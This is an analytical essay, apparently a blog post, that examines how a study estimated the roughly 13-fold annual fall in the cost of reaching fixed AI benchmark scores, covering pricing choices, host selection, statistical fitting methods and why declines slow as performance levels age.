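| January 2026 | E | 75% | $0.02 | $0.02 | $0.02 |

B is cheap but scores below 75%, so the cost of reaching that level stays at 30 cents until C comes out. D is the best model in the table but also the most expensive, so it doesn't lower the cost at 75%. It is the first model to reach 80% or 85%, so the records for those scores start at 40 cents in October. E only just reaches 75%, and it cuts the cost of that level to 2 cents.

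At the 70% level, B qualifies, and the entire 15-fold drop happens in April. The two levels have the same starting cost and the same final cost, but a study that ended in October 2025 would find a 15-fold fall at 70% and only a 3.3-fold fall at 75%. The timing of the drops also affects a fitted trend.

### Choices that change the record

Roodman and Bye describe this step as finding "the cheapest way of hitting a given score" at different points in time. They do not explain how the study treated reasoning effort, price cuts after a model's release, open models with several sellers, or scores that fall between two settings.

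The effort setting can change the cost of an answer about tenfold. For *GPT-6 and GPT-5.6 SVG reasoning-effort comparison*, Willison gave several OpenAI models the same drawing task at each setting. At launch prices, GPT-5.6 Luna's answer cost 0.76 cents at low effort and 7.83 cents at maximum effort. If researchers tested Luna only at maximum effort, they would learn its best score but greatly overestimate the cost of reaching a lower one. Models from 2023 had no such setting, so this mistake would inflate only the recent costs and make the decline look too slow.

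The cost of reaching a score between those of two settings depends on whether one interpolates. Suppose a model scores 70% for 1 cent at low effort and 80% for 4 cents at medium effort. Under the strict definition, reaching 75% costs 4 cents, because only the medium setting scores at least that high. But a buyer could send a random half of the questions to each setting and expect a score of 75% for an average of 2.5 cents. A researcher could also guess that an intermediate setting, if the developer offered one, would reach 75% for about 2 cents, which is halfway between 1 and 4 cents on a logarithmic scale.

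Buyers can mix different models in the same way. In the invented example, sending three quarters of the questions to A and the rest to B reaches 75% for 23 cents in April. From July, a mixture of B and C costs 5 cents, compared with 9 cents for C alone. The series for 75% would run 30, 23, 5, 5 and 2 cents, a smoother decline with the same start and end.

A model's price can fall sharply after release even if the model itself doesn't change. Researchers can use the release price throughout, use the current price throughout, or enter each change on the day it happened. Using the current price backdates every cut. For example, OpenAI lowered the price of o3 by 80% in June 2025, so an answer that cost 30 cents that spring would appear to have cost 6 cents from the start. This would understate the early cost and make the later decline look too slow.

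This choice should matter little in most periods, because Zhu found that prices of the same model fell by only about 10% a year. But summer 2026 was unusual. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Luna on 26 June at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, then cut both prices by 80% on 30 July (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, the three largest AI labs all lowered prices within weeks of each other.

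Temporary discounts need separate treatment, because the lowest cost to date never rises. In August, as Woolf notes, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model in Luna's family, for three months. If a discount like this set a record low, the record would remain after the price went back up.

An open model can have many sellers, because its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and any company with suitable hardware can run it. *How much do tokens really cost?* (Wickham, 2026) lists 21 sellers of Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, whose prices ranged from 59 cents to $1.81 per million tokens for the mix of tokens typical of AI coding work.

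The cheapest seller depends on that mix. Wafer had the lowest price for coding work, which uses a lot of input, but Relace charged less for output. A science question with 250 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens would cost 4.7 cents from Relace, 4.8 cents from Wafer and 7.6 cents from Moonshot, the model's developer. Using the developer's price instead of the cheapest seller's would therefore make the estimated cost about 60% higher.

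However, the cheapest host may not be selling quite the same model. MIRI warns that some hosts quantize models, storing or calculating their numbers with less precision to save money, and may not tell customers. Quantizing can change a model's answers, so if researchers measured the score through one host and took the price from another, they might record a combination of score and price that nobody could buy.

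### From o3 to GPT-5.6 Luna

In the study's example, the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell 725-fold. The published prices, $0.30 for o3 and $0.0004 for GPT-5.6 Luna, give a 750-fold fall because they are rounded. A price shown as $0.0004 can be anything from $0.00035 to $0.00045, and an exact price of $0.000414 would give 725.

This is much faster than the study's average of 13-fold a year. A 725-fold fall in 18 months is about 81-fold a year, or 67% per quarter. At the average rate, the cost would have fallen only 47-fold in that time, to about two thirds of a cent. Roodman and Bye illustrate both rates with the price of a $50,000 car. The car would cost $296 after two years at the average rate, and $69 after 18 months at the rate of the Luna example.

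Roodman and Bye do not explain why they date o3 to 31 January 2025, when OpenAI released o3-mini, but the cost itself gives a good indication of which model they measured. The table shows how many output tokens each stated cost would buy at different list prices, assuming 250 input tokens per question:

| Model and price | Output price per million tokens | Stated cost per question | Output tokens per question |
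|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini at release | $4.40 | $0.30 | 68,000 |
| o3 at release | $40 | $0.30 | 7,400 |
| o3 after the June 2025 cut | $8 | $0.30 | 37,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna at release | $6 | $0.000414 | 27 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna after the July 2026 cut | $1.20 | $0.000414 | 300 |

To cost 30 cents per question, o3-mini would have had to generate an average of roughly 50,000 words of reasoning, which is not believable. The full o3, at its release price, would reach 30 cents with about 7,400 tokens, a normal amount for a reasoning model on a hard science question. So the data most likely contain the full o3 with o3-mini's date.

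With the full o3's April release date, the fall took about 15 and a half months, a rate of roughly 167-fold a year. The choice of date doubles the annual rate in this example, but it should have much less effect on the study's overall result, which also draws on many other models and levels.

Judging by the table, Roodman and Emberson almost certainly used Luna's reduced price. At the release price, $0.000414 would cover the question and only 27 tokens of output, enough for an answer letter and a short sentence. A small model would be unlikely to score 75% on PhD-level science with so little output. The reduced price allows about 300 tokens, or a few short paragraphs of working.

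The timing also fits. OpenAI cut the price on 30 July 2026, one day short of 18 months after 31 January 2025. It had announced the model on 26 June, just under 17 months after the January date. But Roodman and Bye refer to Luna's release, not to a price cut, and OpenAI may have made the model generally available some time after announcing it, so the date alone would not be conclusive.

An average of about 300 tokens also suggests that Luna ran at a low effort setting or with no reasoning. Luna used 1,258 output tokens at low effort in Willison's test, although that test asked for a drawing, which requires a lot of visible output. Roodman and Emberson could hardly have found such a low cost if they had tested Luna only at high effort.

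On these figures, the output price fell 33-fold from o3 to Luna, from $40 to $1.20 per million tokens, and the number of output tokens fell about 25-fold. The total cost fell 725-fold, somewhat less than the product of the two, because input tokens, which make up about an eighth of Luna's cost, fell in price but not in number.

Luna costs far more on longer tasks. The Chinese technology journalist 江 (2026), in *OpenAI突然宣布：GPT-5.6大幅降价，2折起售*, describes a chart in which OpenAI put Luna's cost at about 5 cents per task on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines scores from several tests. That is more than 100 times the cost of a GPQA question, even after the price cut.

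### Why the minimum favours lucky results

Because weaker models sometimes reach a level by chance, searching for the lowest cost tends to select lucky results. In the invented example, if model B's true ability is 72%, it has roughly a 17% chance of scoring 75% or more on a single run of GPQA Diamond. If it does, the measured cost of reaching 75% falls to 2 cents in April, nine months before any model can reliably reach that score at that price. An unlucky result distorts the measured cost less, because another model at a similar price will usually set almost the same record.

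Mistakes in the cost data have the same one-sided effect. Hazy Research's software returns a cost of zero for any model missing from its price tables. In a search for the minimum, that zero would be lower than every real price, though it is harmless for someone who runs a model on their own computer. The same tables list OpenAI's GPT-5-nano at $1 per million input tokens, 20 times the price in *Switchcraft*. A price that is too high would probably go unnoticed, because the model would not set a record.

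A false record matters less when costs are falling quickly. At 13-fold a year, costs halve in a little over three months, so a record at half the true cost will soon be about right. In the example, costs fall anyway when E comes out, so B's lucky score only makes the fall appear too early. A false record matters more near the end of the data, where no later model has yet matched it, and at levels where progress has slowed.

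Researchers can reduce the problem by retesting each model that sets a record and using only the new score. A model that qualified by luck will often fail the second time. Epoch AI usually averages 16 runs on GPQA Diamond, which has much of the same effect. Requiring a model to beat the level by a few points would also help, but would exclude some models that really do qualify.

### List prices and providers' costs

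Nils Lehr, another reader who commented on Roodman and Bye's article, objects that prices may have fallen partly because AI companies subsidise their users, which they can do because investors have allowed them to make large losses. Lehr expects that the decline would be much less steep if prices included those losses.

A subsidy changes the trend only if it has grown. At 13-fold a year, prices fall about 2,200-fold in three years. If sellers charged what it cost to run their models in 2023, but only half of it in 2026, the underlying cost would still have fallen 1,100-fold, or 10.3-fold a year. If the cost had fallen only fivefold a year, sellers would now be charging less than 6% of what it costs to run the models. Subsidies could therefore account for a modest part of the decline, but they could account for most of it only if sellers were taking extreme losses.

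Shrinking profit margins could account for more. MIRI compared GPT-4's launch price in March 2023 with what different companies later charged to run open models, and estimated that OpenAI charged between one and ten times its marginal cost, the extra cost of serving one more request. If the cheapest sellers went from charging ten times marginal cost to charging only marginal cost over three years, the underlying cost fell about sixfold a year instead of 13-fold. This is an extreme case, and MIRI probably overestimated the early margin because it assumed that serving GPT-4 in 2023 cost no more than it would have at the start of 2025.

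Luna's price cut shows that a price can fall much further than the reported cost. *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 costs amid AI price war* (Moyo, 2026) reports that OpenAI described the cut as passing on efficiency gains to customers. The day before, according to 江, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped reduce the cost of serving models by 20% and had made token generation over 15% more efficient. Together, these gains might justify lowering a $1 price to about 70 cents, but OpenAI lowered it to 20 cents. The rest of the cut must have come from earlier savings, a smaller margin or a willingness to lose money.

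Competition is a likely reason for the cut. Woolf points out that, on OpenAI's own chart, Luna would have lost to the Chinese open model DeepSeek V4 Pro without it. *The Price of Progress* likewise attributes falling prices to a combination of economic forces, better hardware and better algorithms. Still, the cut accounts for only a small part of the fall in cost from o3 to Luna. Without it, Luna would have cost about 0.2 cents per question, 145 times less than o3, which is still a fall of about 28-fold a year over 18 months.

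OpenAI halved the price again in September, when it released GPT-6 Luna at 10 cents per million input tokens and 50 cents per million output tokens. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, reports that OpenAI attributed the price cut to better inference and caching. OpenAI does not publish what it costs to run these models, so outsiders cannot check how much of the reduction came from lower costs.

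Open models allow a better check, because independent hosts sell the same model and other people can estimate what it costs to run. Wickham estimated this cost for Kimi K3. A suitable server with eight Nvidia chips costs about $550,000. A three-year loan, data centre space, power and other expenses come to about $23,000 a month. Wickham used a published speed of 6,000 tokens per second per chip and assumed that the server is busy 75% of the time. On those figures, it would process about 93 billion tokens a month, at a cost of 25 cents per million. Six sellers, including Moonshot and Amazon, charged the equivalent of $1.13 per million tokens.

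The estimate has a wide margin for error. At $1.13 per million tokens, the server would cover its costs if it were busy about 16% of the time. At 59 cents, the lowest price on the list, it would need to be busy about 31% of the time. But Wickham leaves out staff costs, calls the analysis crude and took some of the figures from an AI model. The result also depends on whether the published speed applies to the same mix of new input, cached input and output as the price. Cached input takes very little computation, so a server can process it much faster than it can generate new text.

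The cheapest hosts are the weakest part of this check. Wickham suspects that some of them are spending investors' money to win customers, and MIRI also thinks it plausible that they run at a loss. The lowest cost to date would be based on these prices. For Kimi K3, however, the lowest price is only about half of what the six larger sellers charge, so using their prices instead would raise the cost less than twofold. MIRI found a wider gap at the beginning of 2025, when the cheapest host of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B charged 20 cents per million tokens and the median host charged about 70 cents.

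Wickham concludes that the main subsidies are in subscriptions. Citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, Wickham reports that a $200 monthly plan can include $2,000 to $10,000 worth of tokens at list prices. These discounts do not affect a cost calculated from list prices, but they mean some individuals pay much less than that.

Training is a separate expense. Wickham notes that training a model like Kimi K3 may have cost several hundred million dollars, which Moonshot's investors paid. An independent host can run the published model without repaying any of that, so its price can cover its own costs while the developer still loses money. The comparison with independent hosts supports the view that buyers pay at least roughly what it costs to run an open model, but it doesn't show whether they pay enough to fund the next one.

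## Fitting the 47% quarterly decline

Once researchers have the lowest cost to date for each performance level, they need to combine the many falling series into one rate. Roodman and Bye report an average fall of about 47% per quarter, but their summary does not give the equation behind it. The standard method for such data is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the cost.

### Why use logarithms

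A cost that falls by 47% every quarter falls by fewer cents each time. Starting from $1, it drops to 53 cents, then to 28, 15 and 8. On an ordinary graph, the curve drops steeply at first and then runs so close to zero that later declines are hard to see.

A logarithm turns equal ratios into equal distances. Each multiplication by 0.53 subtracts 0.63 from the natural logarithm, whether the cost is a dollar or a hundredth of a cent, so a constant percentage fall becomes a straight line:

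ln(cost) = level constant + slope × time

With time in quarters, the slope is the change in the log cost every three months. The level constant is the log of the fitted cost at time zero, and it is higher for scores that cost more to reach. Two formulas convert the slope into more familiar numbers:

quarterly decline = 1 − e<sup>slope</sup>

annual factor = e<sup>−4 × slope</sup>

The log rate is the natural logarithm of the annual factor, or −4 times the slope. For a 13-fold annual fall it is 2.56. The ratio of two log rates is how many times faster one decline is than the other. A 169-fold annual fall, with a log rate of 5.13, is twice as fast as a 13-fold one because it reaches 13-fold in six months. Zhu uses the same unit and calls it "log points".

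Fitting a straight line to the costs in dollars would give poor results. In the invented example with models A to E, the cost of a 75% score fell from 30 cents to 2 cents in a year. A line fitted to the five quarterly costs drops by 7.7 cents per quarter and reaches minus 7 cents in April 2026. The fit also gives a 2-cent error the same weight in the first quarter as in the last, although 2 cents is a small part of the first cost and all of the last one.

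### Converting the headline rate

Each quarter's 47% decline applies to what remains after the previous quarter, so the fraction remaining after a year is 0.53<sup>4</sup>, or about 0.079. This is a fall of 92%, or 12.7-fold, which rounds to 13-fold. An exact 13-fold annual fall would be 47.3% per quarter.

At 13-fold a year, the cost halves about every 3.2 months:

halving time = 12 months × ln 2 ÷ ln 13 = 3.2 months

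It falls by about 19% a month and takes just under 11 months to fall tenfold.

Roodman and Bye's example of a car that drops from $50,000 to $296 in two years uses the annual factor. A 13-fold annual decline compounds to 169-fold over two years (13 × 13), and $50,000 ÷ 169 is $296. Using the rounded quarterly decline of 47% for eight quarters would give $311 instead. Rounding differences grow quickly when they compound, which is a good reason not to read much into the last digit of any long projection from this rate.

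### Fitting the invented example

The table shows the lowest cost to date for a 75% score in the example, the natural logarithm of that cost, and the cost on the fitted line.

| Date | Lowest cost to date | Natural logarithm | Cost on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $0.30 | −1.20 | $0.41 |
| April 2025 | $0.30 | −1.20 | $0.21 |
| July 2025 | $0.09 | −2.41 | $0.11 |
| October 2025 | $0.09 | −2.41 | $0.06 |
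| January 2026 | $0.02 | −3.91 | $0.03 |

Ordinary least squares chooses the line that makes the sum of the squared vertical gaps as small as possible. For five equally spaced points, the slope has a simple formula, in which *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y*<sub>5</sub> are the logarithms in order:

slope = (−2*y*<sub>1</sub> − *y*<sub>2</sub> + *y*<sub>4</sub> + 2*y*<sub>5</sub>) ÷ 10

This gives −0.66 per quarter. Since e<sup>−0.66</sup> is about 0.52, the cost fell by 48% per quarter, or 14-fold a year.

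The same five models can produce very different rates, depending on which numbers go into the fit:

| Data in the fit | Slope per quarter | Quarterly decline | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% level, one reading per quarter | −0.66 | 48% | 14 |
| 75% level, only the three models that set a record | −0.68 | 49% | 15 |
| 75% level, one reading per month | −0.57 | 43% | 9.6 |
| 75% level, every qualifying model | −0.48 | 38% | 6.9 |
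| 70% level, one reading per quarter | −0.54 | 42% | 8.7 |
| 70% level, only the two models that set a record | −2.71 | 93% | About 50,000 |

The price of both levels fell 15-fold over the year, but a line fitted to the quarterly readings gives only an 8.7-fold fall for the 70% level because it includes three flat quarters after the April drop. Fitting only the models that set a record removes those quarters. This leaves two points three months apart, so the fit extends a single price drop at the same pace over the whole year.

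A fit to every qualifying model includes model D, which is good and expensive, so it shows what sellers charged for models that could score 75%. The other fits show the least a buyer had to pay for that score.

Taking one reading at regular intervals seems the most sensible of these choices for measuring the cost to buyers, since buyers face the flat periods as well as the drops. Even so, switching from quarterly to monthly readings lowers the result from 48% to 43%. Monthly readings add two more at the old 9-cent price after October, but still include only one at 2 cents.

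### Combining levels and benchmarks

Roodman and Emberson's rate covers many performance levels on five benchmarks. A pooled regression can combine them, with a separate constant for each level and one slope shared by all. *The Price of Progress* also fits an exponential trend to prices at a given level of performance. Zhu's index tracks price changes at constant ability with a separate coefficient for each month, estimated within a rolling window, so the trend need not be a straight line.

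The fit needs a separate constant for each level because levels enter the data at different dates. Suppose the cost of an easy level starts at 16 cents and halves every quarter for eight quarters. A harder level enters in the fifth quarter, also at 16 cents, and its cost halves every quarter too. A single line fitted to all 12 costs gives a decline of only 35% per quarter, because the harder level raises the average cost in the later quarters. Fitting a constant for each level gives the correct 50%.

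Fitting a common slope still gives the levels very unequal weights. In a pooled least-squares fit, a level with *n* regular readings has a weight proportional to *n*(*n*<sup>2</sup> − 1), or roughly the cube of the time covered. A level followed for 12 quarters therefore has about 29 times the weight of one followed for four. If the cost fell by 40% per quarter for the 12-quarter level and 60% for the four-quarter level, the pooled fit would give a quarterly decline of 41%, while averaging the two slopes equally would give 51%.

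Roodman and Bye's summary does not say whether each level, benchmark or reading had equal weight. The weighting could make a real difference to the study, because they find that costs fall more slowly as a level gets older. Changing only the benchmark weights would probably have a limited effect, since the rates they report for games and mathematics lie between 39% and 52% per quarter.

Averaging the slopes also gives a lower annual factor than averaging the factors. If one cost falls fourfold a year and another 36-fold, the average factor is 20, while the average slope corresponds to 12-fold, the square root of 4 × 36. The 12-fold figure summarizes the two trends better, because a few extremely fast declines can dominate an average of the factors, especially when the range is as wide as the 9-fold to 900-fold in Epoch AI's March 2025 study.

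### Costs that fall in steps

A straight line can describe the average pace of a cost that falls in steps, but the points near the start and end strongly affect its slope. With five points, the slope formula gives the first and last logarithms twice as much weight as their neighbours and gives the middle one no weight.

If model E in the example had come out in February 2026, just after the data ended, the measured decline for the 75% level would have been 30% per quarter instead of 48%. If E had come out when it did but cost 1 cent instead of 2, the decline would have been 55%, and the annual factor would have risen from 14 to 25. An error in the cost of one recent model can therefore change the measured decline more than several errors in the middle of the period.

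The sharp drop in FrontierMath costs that TechSpot describes came only a few months before the study, so it probably has a large influence on that benchmark's slope. The average across five benchmarks and many performance levels should be steadier than any one series, because the sudden drops don't all happen at the same time.

However, a popular model's price cut can cause sudden drops on several benchmarks at once. If GPT-5.6 Luna was the cheapest model at a given performance level before and after its July 2026 price cut, the cost of that level fell to a fifth in a day. A drop so close to the end of the data would have had an especially large effect on the slope.

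### Why more levels add less evidence than they seem to

In the invented example, the cost series for 73%, 74% and 75% are identical because models A, C and E set the record at all three levels. The series for 70%, 71% and 72% are also identical because B qualifies at each. Choosing levels of 70%, 73%, 74% and 75% would give an average decline of 47% per quarter, while choosing 70%, 71%, 72% and 75% would give 44%. Each choice would produce 20 readings, but both sets would come from the same five models.

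This overlap affects the margin of error more than the rate. The usual formula for a standard error assumes that each reading provides new information. For the five quarterly readings of the 75% level, it gives a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 67% per quarter, or from about 2-fold to 87-fold a year. With 13 monthly readings, the interval shrinks to about 4-fold to 22-fold a year, even though nobody has tested another model and the record still contains only three prices.

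Overlap between benchmarks causes the same problem. A cheap, capable model may set new records in science, mathematics and chess on the day it is released. Results on five benchmarks then confirm that the model is cheap for what it can do, but they are not five separate observations of how often such models appear.

A better test is to leave out one model at a time, rebuild every cost record and fit the trend again. For the 75% level in the example, the decline slows to 30% per quarter without E and speeds up to 53% without A, whose removal delays the start of the record until July. Leaving out D doesn't change the rate. A bootstrap draws many random samples of models, with some models missing and others repeated, and measures how much the rate varies between samples. For the real data, it would make sense to drop or repeat whole families of models, because a developer often releases several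 models at once and changes their prices together.

Roodman and Bye give no standard error or confidence interval in their summary. The real data contain far more models than the example, so the margin must be much narrower than 2-fold to 87-fold. It would still be unwise to treat 13-fold as clearly different from, say, 11-fold, or a quarterly decline of 45%. The study's code and data are public, so other researchers can run these tests.

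A confidence interval would also leave out some of the uncertainty, because it only shows how much the rate might vary with a different sample of models, given one way of measuring cost. Zhu concludes that the measured speed "depends almost entirely on the method of measurement". That conclusion is about bigger choices, such as whether to adjust for quality at all, than the ones in this fit. But the invented example shows that smaller choices can also change the annual factor by a third or more when there are few data.

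### Extending the trend back to 2021

Roodman and Emberson's report gives the 13-fold annual decline as the rate "since 2023", when the benchmark costs begin. The five years in Roodman and Bye's summary also include the "coarser evidence", which goes back to November 2021. OpenAI fully released GPT-3 that month, which Roodman and Bye consider the start of the commercial market for language models. A chart in Stewart's newsletter accordingly labels the AI series 2021–26.

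The five benchmarks could hardly have covered the earlier period. GPT-3's training took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> calculations, and most models trained with that much computation struggle to beat random guessing on GPQA Diamond. Evidence about the cost of GPT-3's abilities therefore has to come from easier tests, such as MMLU.

Roodman and Bye do not say what their coarser evidence consists of. Epoch AI's earlier price data are an example of the kind of information available, listing GPT-3 at $60 per million tokens in November 2021 and $20 in September 2022. Token prices are a better guide to cost for those years than for recent ones, because models did not yet produce long hidden reasoning and the number of tokens per answer varied less.

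That threefold price cut in about ten months equals roughly fourfold a year. At 13-fold a year, the price would have fallen to $7 or $8. This is weak evidence against the extension, because it covers one company's price for one model and depends on where the period ends. If a cheaper model that matched GPT-3 had come out soon afterwards, it could have restored the faster pace.

TechSpot reports that the figures before 2023 come from research and extrapolated trends. If Roodman and Emberson produced any of those figures by extending the later trend backwards, those figures would necessarily show the same rate of decline and could not confirm it.

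At 13-fold a year, costs fell about 2,200-fold in the three years to September 2026. Extending that rate back to November 2021 raises the total to about 240,000-fold, so the coarser evidence for the first 22 months has to support a further fall of about 110-fold. If costs fell only fourfold a year in those months, the average for the whole period would be about 8-fold a year, while the rate since 2023 would still be 13-fold.

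## How the rate differs by subject and slows with time

The 47% quarterly decline is an average over several subjects and over old and new performance levels. Roodman and Bye report slower declines on game puzzles and faster ones on mathematics:

| Subject | Quarterly decline | Annual factor | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game puzzles | 39–43% | 7–10 | 3.7–4.2 months |
| All five benchmarks | 47% | 13 | 3.2 months |
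| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16–19 | 2.8–3.0 months |

These differences compound over time, so a cost that falls by 39% per quarter is about 380 times lower after three years, while one that falls by 52% is about 6,700 times lower. If a chess answer and a mathematics answer both cost $1 at the start, the chess answer would then cost 0.27 cents and the mathematics answer 0.015 cents.

Roodman and Bye give no separate rate for GPQA Diamond, although their main example comes from it. A rough estimate is possible if the ends of the two ranges are the rates for the other four benchmarks and all five count equally. The cost of a fixed level of performance on GPQA Diamond must then have fallen by about 50% per quarter, or 16-fold a year, to bring the average to 47%. Rounding alone could put the quarterly fall anywhere from 46% to 54%, and unequal weights would widen that range.

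The study *Cost-of-Pass* also found that the cost of getting a correct answer on complex quantitative tasks roughly halved every few months. To see what drove this progress, the researchers recalculated the lowest costs as if certain types of model had never existed. They found that reasoning models were essential for complex quantitative tasks, and large models for tasks that require a lot of knowledge.

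Better reasoning may explain why the cost of solving mathematics problems fell so quickly, but it doesn't explain why the cost fell more slowly for chess puzzles, which require reasoning and few facts. A more likely reason for the difference between the two is that developers train models heavily on mathematics.

### FrontierMath's sudden drop

TechSpot reports that FrontierMath costs changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then fell sharply in mid-2026, while costs for some other tasks fell steadily. If FrontierMath's fitted rate is in the 50–52% range, most of its decline must have happened within a few months.

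When a cost stays flat and then drops suddenly, the rate given by a fitted straight line summarises the whole period but is wrong for almost any particular quarter. Suppose a score costs $2 per question in each of six quarterly readings, from January 2025 to April 2026, and 4 cents in July 2026. A line fitted to the logarithms of these costs falls by 34% per quarter. It puts the cost at about 50 cents in April 2026, when buyers paid $2, and at 33 cents in July, when they paid 4 cents.

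The release of GPT-5.6 Luna and its price cut in summer 2026 probably contributed to the real drop. Changes to the benchmark may also have contributed. Epoch AI had released a corrected version of FrontierMath by June. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a news aggregator page, the corrections raised all scores, and Epoch AI went back and added new scores for "a selection of notable models".

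If the cost study used only the corrected version of the test, its results are affected by the selection of models from a list of notable ones. Cheap, little-known models from 2025 are the least likely to be on that list. Without them, costs would seem to drop when newer small models took the corrected test on release. The study's public data should show whether this happened.

### Slower declines at older levels

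Roodman and Bye find that the cost of reaching a performance level falls fastest when that level is new. At first, the cost falls by 66% per quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls by 32% per quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. They describe the later decline as half as fast, based on the quarterly percentages. Measured by annual log rates, which drop from 4.32 to 1.54, the decline slows to little more than a third of its original speed. The cost halves every 1.9 months at first and every 5.4 months after two years.

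FrontierMath seems to be an exception. Almost every score on it was first reached in 2025, and the cost of reaching those scores hardly changed that year. 虎嗅网's *当“思考”开始像电一样便宜* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the full report, gives 25% as an example of a FrontierMath level. The 66% initial rate is an average, and some levels may stay expensive for a year before a cheaper model reaches them.

One common way to estimate an effect of age is to add a squared term to the regression:

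ln(cost) = level constant + *b* × age + *c* × age<sup>2</sup>

Age is the time since any model first reached the level. The slope at a given age is *b* + 2*c* × age, so the decline slows if *c* is positive. With age in years, Roodman and Bye's two rates correspond to *b* = −4.32 and *c* = 0.69. The log rate then declines evenly, and the cost of a new level falls 37-fold in the first year and 9.4-fold in the second, or about 350-fold over the two years. At a constant 13-fold a year, it would fall 169-fold over the same period.

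Roodman and Bye do not say which functional form the study used, and the choice matters even when the starting and two-year rates are the same. The table compares a constant rate with three ways of getting from 75-fold to 4.7-fold a year:

| Path of the log rate | Fall in the first year | Fall in two years | Fall in the third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 13-fold | 169-fold | 13-fold |
| Drops by the same amount each month | 37-fold | 350-fold | 2.3-fold |
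| Drops by the same percentage each month | 29-fold | 220-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Inversely proportional to age plus 13 months | 22-fold | 140-fold | 3.8-fold |

In the last case, most of the slowdown comes early, and the cost of a new performance level falls less over two years than it would at the average rate. In all three cases the cost falls faster than average in the first year, but the two published rates aren't enough to establish that it also does so over two years.

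The path with an even decline also stops being valid soon afterwards, because its log rate reaches zero after about three years and one month. From then on the formula gives rising costs, but the lowest cost to date can never rise. Researchers could avoid choosing a formula by calculating the average decline separately for each age group, such as performance levels less than six months old, though each group would contain less data.

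### Could the slowdown come from the data?

The cost of a performance level can appear to fall more slowly as the level ages even if age has no effect. If the costs of all levels had fallen faster in 2023 than in 2026, most readings from old levels would come from the later, slower years, and the slowdown would appear to be caused by age.

Dichter, writing for CatalystNeuro in August 2026, found that a given level of ability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier, and that the decline was accelerating. A general acceleration would partly hide a slowdown as each level of ability ages, so the true effect of age may be larger than the measured one.

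Differences between levels are harder to rule out. By September 2026, only levels that a model had reached by September 2024 were two years old, and those are mostly the easier ones. If easy levels had always become cheaper more slowly than hard ones, a pooled fit could show a slowdown even if no single level had slowed. Researchers could check this by using only levels with at least two years of data, so that the early and late rates come from the same levels.

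Epoch AI's March 2025 study had the same ambiguity. Its fastest price declines were also the most recent, which could mean either that all prices had started to fall faster or that prices always fall fast for newly reached performance levels.

### How the average depends on the mix of levels

If the logarithm of the rate declines steadily, the cost of reaching a performance level falls faster than the study's average of 13-fold a year until that level is about 15 months old, and more slowly after that.

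An average age of 15 months is plausible for the data. If models had reached new levels at an even pace from January 2023 to September 2026, and every reading had equal weight, the average age would be a third of that period, or about 15 months.

The average rate depends on the mix of older and newer levels. If researchers repeated the study a year later with only the same levels, each level's readings would be about six months older on average. By the same formula, the headline rate would drop from 13-fold to about 6.5-fold a year, even though every level had followed exactly the path that the first study found. Adding many new levels would lower the average age and raise the rate. At an average age of six months, the rate would be 37-fold a year.

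Age could also explain part of the difference between subjects. An age gap of just over six months would account for the whole difference between the middle of the games range and the middle of the mathematics range. But the mathematics levels may not be younger, because the higher chess scores are recent too. A regression that includes both age and subject could separate the two effects.

### Why new levels might fall faster

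Roodman and Bye suggest that AI companies can charge a premium for a short time after they reach a new level, until competition and better technology bring the price down. 虎嗅网's commentary describes a similar sequence and adds that a new capability is the most valuable one to copy, so competitors put the most effort into making it cheaper. One method is distillation, or training a small model on the output of a large one.

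If the cost of a level fell 4.7-fold a year from the start, it would fall 22-fold in two years. The path with an even decline gives a 350-fold fall, 16 times more. A premium on new levels could explain part of this difference. MIRI estimated that many proprietary models sell at a substantial mark-up, but that doesn't establish how large the premium on a new level is. If companies at first charged ten times what it cost them to run the model, and this mark-up disappeared within two years, it would account for about 83% of the extra 16-fold fall on a logarithmic scale. Charging three times the cost would account for about 40%.

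Companies could remove a premium by cutting the price of an existing model, as OpenAI did when it made o3 80% cheaper two months after its release, but such cuts seem to be unusual. Zhu calculates that an index of price changes for existing models misses 87% of the decline in quality-adjusted token prices, so most of the decline came from new models that offered more for the money. Those models may have had lower mark-ups, lower running costs or both, so Zhu's result doesn't rule out a premium.

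Another explanation is that the first model to reach a level is usually larger than the task requires, because it tends to be the most capable model of its time and its developer built it for harder work as well. *The Price of Progress* notes that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models. MIRI found that a model's size predicts its price well, so a smaller model that can do the same task can be much cheaper even at the same profit margin.

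The first model to reach a performance level may also need very high reasoning effort to do so. According to 虎嗅网's commentary, Roodman and Emberson drew a curve of score against inference spending for each model, then took the lowest cost across all the curves. Near the top of such a curve, a few extra points can cost a great deal. Suppose a model reaches 75% only at maximum effort, using 50,000 output tokens per question. A slightly better model with the same token price might need just 5,000 tokens because it can reach 75% with less effort. The cost would fall tenfold at once, and the next small improvement would save far less.

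The o3 and Luna example supports this explanation. The number of output tokens per question fell about 25-fold, which a smaller profit margin can't explain. A shrinking premium may account for part of the 33-fold fall in the output price, but smaller models and better hardware must also have contributed.

Even with no progress, the lowest cost would fall quickly at first and then more slowly as more models became available. Suppose the costs of qualifying models are spread at random between 1 cent and $1, evenly on a logarithmic scale, and this range never changes. The lowest cost is typically about 10 cents with one model, 4.6 cents with two, 2.5 cents with four and 1.6 cents with nine. Buyers still save money from this wider choice.

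The price of reading the question limits how far costs can fall and could also slow the decline. It has probably had little effect so far, since input tokens make up only about an eighth of even Luna's cost on GPQA Diamond. If input prices stayed the same and the rest of the cost fell 13-fold a year, the total would fall by 41% in the next quarter instead of 47%. Input would have to make up about a third of the cost to slow that decline to 32%.

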